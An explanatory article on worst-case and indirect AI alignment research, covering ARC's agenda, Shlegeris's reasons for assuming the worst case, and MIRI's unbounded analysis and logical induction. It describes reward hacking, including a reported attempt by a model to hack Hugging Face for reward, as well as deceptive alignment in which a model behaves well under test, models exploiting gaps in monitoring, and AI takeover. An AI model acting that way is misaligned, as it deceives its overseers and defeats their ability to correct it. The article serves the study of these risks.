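# Worst-case and indirect research in AI alignment: how problems are chosen, worked on and judged

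## What worst-case and indirect alignment research are

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their builders and users want. Most of them work on existing models. They measure an unwanted behaviour, change the training or the monitoring, and measure again. A smaller number do worst-case or indirect research. Worst-case researchers look for methods that would prevent disaster under every plausible account of what neural networks learn, including the unlikely ones. Indirect researchers work on intermediate results, such as a definition or a way of estimating something, that don't make any deployed system safer by themselves but should let someone build a safe one later. A researcher can do either without the other, though the two often go together. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does both, and the older Machine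 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has also done both.

### Alignment and how it can fail

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what we want it to do. Researchers often call this "intent alignment", to distinguish it from competence. Rohin Shah gave Perry the same definition in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, and added that an aligned system may still make mistakes or not know how best to help. A common example of misalignment is a system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible while humanity wants to flourish. Christiano told Filan that he accepts comparing such a system to a bad employee, if one imagines ten bad employees for every human. In that situation, people may have nobody else to give the work to, and the systems may be able to stop them from taking it back.

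Much misalignment is mild. Christiano worries most about a narrower kind, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) calls this "egregious misalignment". It could arise in two ways.

One is reward hacking. Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards higher scores, or "reward". A model hacks its reward when it raises the score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. In a hypothetical case Christiano gave in 2021, an agent asked to design a computing cluster instead corrupts the benchmarks its trainers use to judge the cluster. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a real case, in which a model tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. Developers can penalise such behaviour when they catch it. Christiano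 worries that the penalty may teach a model to avoid getting caught, and that a very capable model could do this best by keeping humans from noticing the problem or regaining control.

The other route is deceptive alignment, which many researchers also call scheming. The model has a long-term goal that its developers did not intend, recognises when they are testing it, and behaves well so that they will deploy it. Good test results are then weak evidence of alignment, because even a model whose only goal was to spread as widely as possible would look aligned in every evaluation. Training would reward the good behaviour and leave the goal in place. Christiano thinks it "quite possible" that current training ends in one of these two outcomes, though he does not claim that it must. He also thinks developers have only crude tools for steering which way a model goes.

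Since behaviour can mislead, some researchers look inside the model. A neural network uses a very large collection of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what that arithmetic computes, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its machine code. This work is far from complete. Christiano gives the example of simple mathematics problems generated at random. GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's models, solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works, so the rate has to be measured by running the model and counting its correct answers.

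### Direct targets and indirect objectives

A direct empirical target is a measured improvement in the behaviour of an existing model. Suppose a company's coding model cheats on its tests, so the company builds training environments that penalise cheating, trains the model on them, and counts how often the new version cheats. The target is a lower cheating rate, and anyone with access to the model can check whether the rate fell. They can't tell from the rate alone why it fell, because it could be the same for a model that has lost its tendency to cheat and a model that has learned to cheat only where nobody looks.

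ARC's work is an example of an indirect objective. As Christiano describes the plan in *Returning to ARC*, it has three steps:

- Find mechanistic explanations for how a powerful network behaves during training.
- Use those explanations to predict how the network will behave in new situations.
- Use the predictions to define a better loss function, the quantity that training drives down.

Only the last step changes a model that anyone would use. ARC works mainly on the first step because Christiano expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck.

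An "explanation" here means an account that derives a result from the structure of the problem. For example, one can estimate how often whole numbers near a million are prime by sampling some and counting the primes. One can also use number theory, which puts the share of primes near *N* at about 1/ln *N*, or roughly 7% near a million, and the count agrees. Christiano wants the second kind of answer for neural networks. If researchers knew mechanistically why a model's predictions are good in training, they could tell when its accuracy would collapse, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

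The chain of steps between the research and its purpose can be even longer. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Researcher (expression of interest)*, a recruitment page, describes the organisation's general agenda as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. ARC then spent a couple of years on one approach to ELK, a formal account of the heuristic reasoning that could be used to analyse networks. A theorem about heuristic reasoning is therefore meant to help with ELK, which is meant to help with safety. If either step fails, even a correct theorem could leave AI systems unchanged, whereas a company that lowers its cheating rate has made at least that improvement.

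An objective is indirect if its safety benefit depends on a later step. For ARC, the distinction between direct and indirect work roughly matches the one between experiments and theory. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's reputation as "unusually theoretical and abstract", while mechanistic interpretability seems more concrete and approachable. But interpretability can be an indirect objective too. Researchers in its most ambitious branch experiment on real networks, hoping to find explanations strong enough to train models against, and Christiano considers that branch quite similar to ARC's agenda. Tests that detect misalignment are hard to classify as direct or indirect because they concern existing models, but the problems they detect still need a remedy.

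"Indirect normativity" is a proposal to define an AI's goal as whatever an idealised human judgement would endorse, such as the verdict people would reach with far more time and information, instead of writing down human values. "Indirect" here describes how the goal is specified, whereas in "indirect objective" it describes how a piece of research contributes to safety. In *My research methodology*, Christiano lists indirect normativity among the ideas that made the problem look less hopeless to him, but ARC's search for explanations does not depend on it. Intent alignment also does not require anyone to settle what is ultimately valuable. Shah told Perry that he was pessimistic about any scheme that must work out the underlying human values, including questions of population ethics and infinite value, before anyone builds human-level AI.

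### Three meanings of "worst case"

Christiano's use of the phrase concerns ignorance about facts. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment, he observes, depend on details that nobody yet knows: what kinds of thing neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how they change as they grow. He wants a method that works however those questions come out. A commenter on his essay put the aim in logical form, which can be written as

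∃*A* ∀*w* ∈ *W*: *A* is safe in *w*,

where *A* is an alignment method and *W* is the set of plausible worlds. The order of the quantifiers matters, since one method has to cope with every world. If there were a hundred equally likely worlds and a method worked in 95 of them, a researcher who cared about the typical case might be content. By the worst-case standard the method has failed.

Christiano also requires the method to be competitive, meaning that it is cheap enough and performs well enough that developers would use it instead of an unsafe one. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because a system that does nothing would never deceive anyone. In practice, he looks for a method for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, meaning a concrete account of how the method leads to egregious misalignment. This test is weaker than the formula, because a failure story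 may exist that nobody has thought of. When a commenter raised this gap, Christiano replied that it would start to matter once there was a method with no known failure story, which he thought was a long way off.

Another meaning comes from computer security, where the worst case is whatever an intelligent adversary can find. A flaw that random use would trigger once in a billion times is harmless in most engineering, but it makes a lock insecure because burglars look for such flaws. In alignment, the adversary may be an outside attacker or the model itself, searching for gaps in its developers' oversight. This meaning overlaps with Christiano's. If networks could plausibly learn to look for gaps in oversight, a method that works in every plausible world has to withstand that search. In his replies to comments, however, Christiano suggests that alignment is more about not creating the adversary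 in the first place, and that it is unclear whether this resembles defending a system against one.

Tobias Baumann, by contrast, uses "worst-case" to refer to how bad the outcome could be. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he applies the phrase to technical work that reduces s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He says that alignment does not rule out such outcomes, because an AI under full human control could also bring them about. He wants advanced AI not to create large amounts of suffering as a means to its ends, and he wants conflicts between AI systems, or between them and humans, not to escalate through extortion and threats. A method could pass Christiano's test and still produce a perfectly obedient system whose owner uses it to threaten people. Conversely, a "fail-safe" measure could meet Baumann's aim if it guaranteed only that a misaligned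 system failed without vast suffering, but Christiano would count the same system as a failure. Baumann regards the two kinds of work as complementary, but they are separate subjects. From here on, "worst case" refers to unfavourable answers to empirical questions and to adversarial search, not to s-risks.

### How high a standard

"Works in the worst case" is one of several standards a researcher might set before being satisfied with a proposal. A commenter on *My research methodology* arranged five of them in order of strictness and asked Christiano whether the breakdown was right:

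1. Naive: there is a story about how the scheme works. The commenter expected many AI companies to stop here.
2. Typical-case: people have tried hard to think of ways the scheme could fail, and failure still does not look like the most likely outcome. The commenter expected this of the better companies, those with large and respected safety teams.
3. Worst-case: people have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible failure. This was the commenter's reading of Christiano.
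4. Ordinary paranoia: people have tried hard and cannot think of any failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: in addition to the standard of ordinary paranoia, someone can write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, with premises that are concrete, free of value-laden terms and each very likely true. The commenter attributed this to MIRI, with a question mark, and saw traces of it in Christiano too.

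The last two names come from computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, thinks that ordinary paranoia is not enough to keep a system secure and that deeper skills are needed. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* discusses this view.

Christiano answered that he does not see levels three and four as very different; they lie on a spectrum, and he saw no need for a firm line between them. As work continues, the most plausible remaining failure becomes less and less plausible, and the goal is to make it obviously and completely implausible. He called level five a stopping point further along the same spectrum. After trying for a while to invent a failure story, researchers can start asking why the stories seem impossible, and try to argue that there cannot be one. He also expected experiments to increasingly replace this kind of theory as work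 moves in that direction.

The commenter's follow-up question, about what counts as plausible, is harder to settle. Level three becomes level four if almost anything counts, and level two if only likely events do. Christiano told Shah in the same discussion that he treats a story as basically plausible until something proves it implausible, which puts his practice closer to paranoia than the label "worst-case" might suggest. He does not demand certainty, though. At best, he expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a literal proof of safety.

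### Who has worked this way

MIRI has done theoretical work on the safety of advanced AI since the 2000s, long before there were language models to test. Christiano was writing about the alignment of systems built with ordinary machine learning by 2016, when he published his essay on "prosaic" alignment, but he then turned to applied work for some years. The OpenAI Foundation, which has since appointed him to its board, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He founded ARC in 2021, announcing it that April according to Leo (2022), and went back to theory. For a time, ARC also housed a team that evaluated existing models, and that team became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano later went into government, where he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his website. He returned to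 ARC as executive director in summer 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. The founders of Sequent, a newer nonprofit, want more confidence in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligent system, and they hope to get it through a mixture of theory, experiment and heavy automation.

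## Deciding whether to assume the worst case

Preparing for every plausible world takes effort away from the more likely ones, so a researcher needs a reason to do it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) listed six reasons for doing so, which he thought people often confuse. He distinguished them by how someone relying on each should answer a critic who calls a scenario far-fetched.

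### When something is searching for the flaw

Suppose an AI with bad goals proposes actions, and ten smart people check each proposal for hidden traps. Shlegeris expects the AI to propose something harmful that all ten miss. Harmful actions may be a tiny share of those available, but that doesn't make the AI unlikely to choose one, because it isn't picking at random. The same applies to other AIs or humans looking for a weakness. If a critic calls such an action far-fetched, a defender of the worst-case assumption can agree that it would be strange but reply that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The critic then has to show that there is no such selection, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard for the adversary to find.

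Yudkowsky defended this attitude in two fictional dialogues. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write. Coral cares less about an attacker's malice than about the optimisation. She says that a force selecting for weird states of a program can reach ones its designers never imagined, and that a system that had no way to misbehave would be safe even from a cleverer opponent.

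Yudkowsky takes the phrase "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier. An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and adds a defence against each one. Someone with the security mindset looks for shaky assumptions in the argument that the system is safe, and changes the design so that the argument no longer depends on them. The argument should also depend on as few assumptions as possible, according to the reference entry *security mindset*. For example, an argument that depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, has about a 60% chance of holding. With three such assumptions, each 99% likely, the chance is about 97%.

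This care slows development. In the second dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral says that building a secure version of a novel product takes at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, than building a careless version with equally good people. She calls even this a very optimistic lower bound. She also concedes that many products don't need such care. If the software handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone, the company may do better to fix bugs as they turn up.

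A commenter on the dialogue took that concession further. Banks lose a small fraction of their yearly costs to fraud and spend less on prevention than security experts would like, and the commenter wondered whether this was a mistake. But a bank can reimburse its customers and keep operating. The comparison helps with AI only if developers can also recover from their failures, and they might not be able to retrain a model that had taken control from them.

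### Why gradient descent is not an adversary

Another reason for pessimism is the belief that most of the neural networks training could produce may be misaligned. If they are, developers will probably get a misaligned one, even though gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to lower the loss, isn't designed to produce misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues claim in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment, which Shlegeris interprets as an argument of this kind.

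People who hold this view think the bad outcome is likely, so they should simply disagree with anyone who calls it far-fetched. The two sides should then argue about what the distribution of networks looks like. Shlegeris says that if half of the networks that training might produce were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving. The proportion of aligned networks would matter very little against an adversary.

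He caught himself mixing up these two cases. A misaligned model may search for gaps in its developers' defences, but gradient descent does not. Suppose training could end in any of 1,000 equally likely models, ten of which would deceive their developers. A change that rules out nine of the ten cuts the chance of a deceptive model from 1% to about 0.1%. Now suppose the developers already have a deceptive model, and it knows ten ways past their monitoring. If they block nine, it can still use the tenth, so they have gained almost nothing. A bad model that training never produces cannot interfere with anything, so what matters before training ends is how common such models are, not whether one could exist.

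Gradient descent favours networks that score well rather than picking at random, so it can favour reward hacking without anyone intending that, which is Coral's point about optimisation without malice. The relevant share is therefore that of bad models among those that training favours, which could be much higher than their share among all possible networks.

### Solving a harder problem than the real one

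The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They didn't believe somebody was always listening, but the assumption was simple, and a scheme that worked under it would also work if the eavesdropper caught only some messages, or none. If they had found no such scheme, they would have learned that privacy requires some other way to keep people from reading the messages.

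Shlegeris sees the same habit in alignment. Researchers insist on competitive methods in case developers race each other, even though they don't believe that coordination between governments and companies will fail completely. Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed way of training models against failures that nobody can yet trigger with an actual input. Researchers who work on it assume that they have no interpretability tools. They may well expect to have some, but they want an alternative in case the tools don't work.

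A researcher with this motive can agree with the critic that the scenario is surprisingly bad. They can reply that a solution to it would probably work however the facts turn out, and that nobody has yet shown that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. The second point matters a lot, because each added assumption makes any solution more general but less likely to exist. A researcher who rules out help from coordination, interpretability and every favourable fact about training may spend years on a problem with no solution while easier versions, closer to the real situation, go unsolved.

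### Where extra progress helps most

A researcher can also choose bad scenarios because effort makes more difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *p*, is a logistic function of how far alignment progress, *a*, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, *d*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

The curve is S-shaped. It is flat where progress falls far short of the difficulty, steep where the two are about equal, and flat again where progress is far ahead. Its slope with respect to progress is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small step of 0.1 in *a* raises the chance of success by roughly 0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*):

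| Chance of success before the step | Slope | Gain from a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | about 0.1 percentage point |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 0.1 point |

The same progress is worth about 25 times as much when success has a 50% chance as when it is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

Consider an optimist who thinks there is an 85% chance of an easy world, where success is 99% likely, and a 15% chance of a middling world, where it is 50% likely. She expects about a 92% chance of success overall. Suppose the same amount of progress would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points in the easy world and by 2.5 points in the middling one. A project that helps only in the easy world then adds 0.85 × 0.1, or less than 0.09 points, to her overall chance of success, while one that helps only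 in the middling world adds 0.15 × 2.5, or nearly 0.38 points. She should choose the second project, although she thinks its world is unlikely and worse than she expects. If a critic calls the scenario far-fetched, she can agree and say that she works on it because she can make the biggest difference there.

Suppose a pessimist gives 85% to a hard world, where success has a 1% chance, and 15% to the same middling world. His gains are the same as the optimist's, so he should also work on the middling world, which for him is better than expected. Shlegeris concludes that this argument pushes people towards surprisingly bad worlds only if they put the chance of doom below 50%, and that everyone above 50% should aim at surprisingly good ones.

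Yudkowsky's second dialogue illustrates the flat bottom of the curve. Amber has invested in Mr Topaz's company, which builds trading drones, and he sees no need to think about security yet. She wants Coral to advise him, arguing that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The same improvement would raise the chance from 15%, her example of a project worth helping, to about 47%.

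Amber then suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because Amber can only win if Coral is wrong. This looks like the pessimist's reasoning, but Coral thinks it is nearly always a mistake. She can imagine someone doing it once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely condition. People who do it whenever their prospects look poor accumulate conditions, and three independent ones at 10% each leave them planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand. The pessimist in the calculation avoids this mistake by working on the middling world while still giving it a probability of only 15%.

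The calculation also assumes that a unit of progress takes the same effort in every world and that nobody else is working on any of them. If most researchers were already working on the middling world, a neglected harder or easier one might offer more. The logistic argument doesn't support the full worst-case standard, because it implies that a researcher should neglect worlds where success is almost impossible. Someone who wants one method for every plausible world has to appeal to an adversary or to the value of a general solution to justify that goal.

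### Small risks that add up, and optimistic plans

Some projects succeed only if none of a long list of unlikely accidents happens. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the team of labellers who help train an advanced AI and poison its data, but he guesses that there are around 100 scenarios about as plausible as that one. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one happened would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. Shlegeris calls the habit of preventing such failures one by one "Murphyjitsu". Someone who does this can agree with a critic that a scenario probably won't come up and still say that it seems worth preventing. Removing a single 1% risk from the hundred lowers the total by less than half a percentage point, so the work is worthwhile only if people get through much of the list or if each item takes little effort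 to fix.

The last reason on the list is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. Shlegeris credits the suggestion to Ryan Greenblatt but doesn't say how someone relying on it would reply to the critic. A natural reply would be that plans of this kind usually go worse than their makers expect. That is a reason to lower one's overall estimate of success, but it can't establish that any particular disaster is likely.

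A reviewer of the post complained that the list has no clear unifying idea, that it mentions the logistic idea without developing it, and that items such as the planning fallacy seem like afterthoughts. The reviewer also thought the replies to "far-fetched" were only things to say when challenged and didn't show deep differences between the arguments. Another reader said the post revealed a confusion they hadn't known they had and gave them a good framework for thinking about it.

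Mary Phuong's suggestion, which Shlegeris includes at the end, partly supplies the missing idea. She separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the worlds where they do. An adversary, a mostly bad space of models and the planning fallacy are reasons for belief. The cryptographer's method and the logistic argument are reasons for focus, and they apply even if we don't expect things to go badly. Murphyjitsu involves both, since each accident is unlikely but the chance of at least one may not be small. Much confusion comes from treating a reason for focus as evidence, for example by concluding that interpretability will fail because a useful research problem assumes that it will.

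### Christiano's case for a backup plan

Someone can expect existing methods to hold and still choose to work on the case where they fail, as Christiano did when he returned to ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

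He sorts most current alignment research into three kinds, and thinks each could reach a limit that more effort wouldn't move:

- Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise well. If very capable models end up doing whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set it up, all of these adjustments fail together.
- Others build monitoring and controls, or remove incentives to take over. Christiano says that even optimists usually expect this to stop working once humans cannot recognise a malicious act when someone points it out to them.
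- A third group detects misalignment. Developers who detect it may have no good response except to slow down or put more effort into the other two kinds of work.

He argues that if all this fails, existing work will have given people time to find something else, probably months or years rather than decades. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Immediate threats would take up most of people's attention, and AI systems might still do poor conceptual research, so he wants some of the thinking done now. He also doubts that watching current methods fail would suggest a replacement, because a model that hacks a company for reward and one that tries to overthrow a government could differ only in capability.

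His argument combines two of Shlegeris's reasons. He is working on a scenario he considers less likely than not, because he thinks an extra researcher can make an unusually large difference there. Within that scenario, he wants general methods. In a reply to a comment, he said he really cares whether ARC's methods would work even if ordinary training reliably produced models that game it.

Paul Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. That October he told journalists it was closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including some smaller benefits, will reduce the risk of takeover "by a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

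That example is a relative cut of 2% and an absolute cut of 0.4 percentage points. In 249 cases out of 250, the work would make no difference to whether AI takes over. The figure is also much smaller than the 10% chance of success might suggest. If success removed the whole risk, and if it could come only from the work ARC does now, a 10% chance of it would cut the risk from 20% to 18%. Christiano claims a fifth of that. Success might not remove all the risk, and ARC or somebody else might get there without the next few years of work. Suppose success would halve the risk. Then a cut of 0.4 points means that this work raises the chance of success by only 4 percentage points, so some of the 10% would have existed anyway. (The sum treats ARC's success as unrelated to how dangerous the world is, and ignores the smaller benefits.)

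Christiano still calls the next few years at ARC an exceptional opportunity. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some of these gambles would succeed and the total risk would fall a great deal. About 34 independent projects, each cutting the remaining risk by 2%, would halve it. But he now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding rather than follow his approach, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods.

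### The dispute over the odds

One commenter denied that there are "existing techniques" that might scale. The commenter argued that most alignment work consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique companies actually use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. The commenter also said that the recent hacking incidents seemed to occur at similar rates across models, even though their developers had invested very differently in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts adjusting training environments, training on documents about intended behaviour and running a simple monitor as existing techniques, and gives them better odds than the commenter does. The commenter still thought the case for them was very weak, but agreed that success was not impossible.

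If the commenter is right, 20–30% is far too low. That would strengthen the case for a backup plan, since we would be more likely to need one. It would weaken the case for ARC in particular only if the situations that need a backup were so difficult that ARC had almost no chance in them.

Christiano himself raises a more damaging objection, which is that takeover could happen in the other 70–80% of worlds because developers implemented workable methods badly. Today's systems are not at the limit of existing methods, and he thinks developers could push those methods much harder. He calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, and says that a technical person's default should be to reduce that risk. Suppose that methods break down in 25% of worlds, and that takeover happens in half of those and in 10% of the rest. The total risk is then 20%, and 7.5 points of it come from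 bad implementation. A company could match ARC's 0.4 points by preventing about one in nineteen of the takeovers caused by bad implementation. These inputs are invented, but with anything like them, a modest improvement in ordinary practice could be enough.

Other researchers think existing methods will probably be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects developers to be able to learn from many failures, because AI has improved smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction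 from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. If the risk falls along a logistic curve as alignment progresses, moving from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of those ranges, reduces the value of an extra unit of progress by about three-quarters.

Christiano has since put the chance of takeover much higher, at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). That figure assumes no slowdown, so it doesn't directly replace the 20% in his example. If ARC's relative contribution stayed at 2%, it would be worth one percentage point at that level of risk. But *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he also sees a reasonable chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a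 year, and ARC's 10% depends on finishing before such systems arrive. As an immediate remedy, he proposes pausing frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, which would also give a backup plan more time.

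## Choosing an intermediate problem

Researchers have chosen indirect objectives in three ways. MIRI's researchers made the alignment problem as easy as they could and looked for what they still couldn't solve. Christiano separated out a part of the problem that might be solved on its own. A group led by Dalrymple began with the guarantee they wanted and listed what they would need to get it.

### Easier versions that nobody can solve

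Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, described how it chose problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). Its researchers asked what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and the AI had a very simple goal. From these problems, they kept only those that they could already do useful mathematics on and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve anyway. The problem also had to be one that people couldn't safely hand to a machine before solving it themselves, since a machine that reasons unreliably is a poor choice for designing a reliable one.

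Soares asks the reader to imagine having a computer the size of Jupiter and wanting to make as much diamond as possible, without caring what gets taken apart for the carbon. He argues that we still wouldn't know what program to write.

Other tasks would be easy with such a computer. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It could discard those that conflict with what it has seen and give the answers that the rest predict will score well. This would be absurdly slow, but it would work, and the program would never have to look inside its hypotheses, because each one outputs a score. (If the box could break, the best-scoring plan would probably be to open it and change the score.)

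The machine isn't given a score for the amount of diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to build a model that allows this, even with unlimited computing power. The exercise therefore narrowed a vague worry about goals to the question of how a model can represent the same thing at several levels of detail.

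Yudkowsky calls this method "unbounded analysis", and his entry of that name on the reference site Arbital uses chess as its main example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves, which is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could have finished the search. Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, and its designers needed several further ideas, such as a way to skip branches that can't affect the choice of move.

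Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't follow necessarily from what came before. He had noticed the branching that makes chess hard to compute, but he didn't have the idea of a search tree, so he couldn't have begun to write a practical program.

If we can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power, we can't solve it with a real computer either, so we must be missing an idea. But even after we find a solution that uses infinite computing power, a practical one may still be decades away.

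Yudkowsky defended the method again in MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of orbits. Beth wants to know how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She also admits that the problem may turn out not to matter, because it's hard to tell in advance which questions are important. Readers know that orbits were the right thing to study, but MIRI's researchers didn't know whether their own problems were. The dialogue therefore explains why someone might work on a simplified problem, but it doesn't show that MIRI had picked good ones.

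### Logical induction

One question MIRI reached in this way was how to reason about facts that one could work out but hasn't. Probability theory describes how to learn from observations, but it assumes that we already know every logical consequence of what we believe. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. It follows logically from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, that the digit is a 7. By the laws of probability, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

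An AI trying to predict what its own code, or a successor's, will do is in the same position as someone who hasn't calculated the digit. It can read the program but may lack the time or computing power to run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoning well in this position.

They treat beliefs as prices in a market. For each mathematical sentence φ there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day *n*, written ℙₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ. Meanwhile a slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences, *D*₁ ⊆ *D*₂ ⊆ *D*₃ and so on. Traders buy and sell shares at the going prices. Each trader is a program that must choose its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed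 a fixed sum while its possible profits grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with what the theorem prover has shown so far. The criterion is then short:

ℙ is a logical inductor over *D* if no efficiently computable trader exploits ℙ relative to *D*.

Suppose the market prices φ at 30 cents and "not φ" at 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 70 cents and be certain of receiving $1, without knowing what φ is about. If the market kept offering gaps like this, the trader could repeat the purchase and make unlimited money, so a logical inductor must learn to close them. Other traders look for other patterns, and the prices end up reflecting the patterns they find.

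The traders' orders must also change continuously with prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would leave the market with no stable price. If its orders change continuously instead, it neither buys nor sells at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells. This is how Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the usual paradoxes of a reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs.

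They proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion. In outline, it combines more and more traders into one large trader each day and sets prices at which that trader has nothing left to gain. They also proved that any logical inductor has a long list of good properties:

- Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit.
- It learns patterns before the theorem prover confirms them. If a program only ever produces outputs within some range, the inductor comes to expect this in good time.
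- If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, it gives each about a 10% chance of being a 7.
- It learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

The paper collects 17 of the requirements that philosophers and mathematicians had suggested for a reasoner of this kind, and the algorithm meets 12 of them. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it only to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice, and the other ten properties followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, which seems fair.

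Of the remaining five, one is incompatible with two of those the algorithm meets. The algorithm is also inefficient, and it has no way to decide what to think about. Nobody can compute in advance how long its beliefs will take to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Like Shannon's chess paper, it gives a solution in principle, but Shannon's program would have played perfectly if someone could have run it. A logical inductor would supply only one ingredient of a safe AI, and it wouldn't show how to make a machine pursue diamonds.

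### When the simplification removes the problem

Yudkowsky warns that unbounded analysis, which assumes unlimited computing power, can mislead by simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. Suppose we want to know how an agent could build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could check the successor by simulating it exactly. But the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable as its maker. Yudkowsky suggests stating what was wrong with the solution as a new requirement, then trying again. Here, the new requirement is that the agent must approve its successor without predicting its every action.

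The other is to hide the confusing part behind a symbol. For example, someone might propose that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and write several pages of formulas without saying how to calculate ideal goodness. He says that one warning sign in both cases is that the paper is too easy to write.

Some critics think the assumption of unlimited computing power itself causes the trouble. Jacob Cannell, replying to Soares's essay, compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many special-case approximations and judge them by experiment. He thought a machine with vast computing power would model the far future in so much detail that nobody could say which futures it should prefer. He suggested that perhaps AI should start with a small model and small goals and extend both together, as children do. Soares answered that one can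 always leave spare computing power unused.

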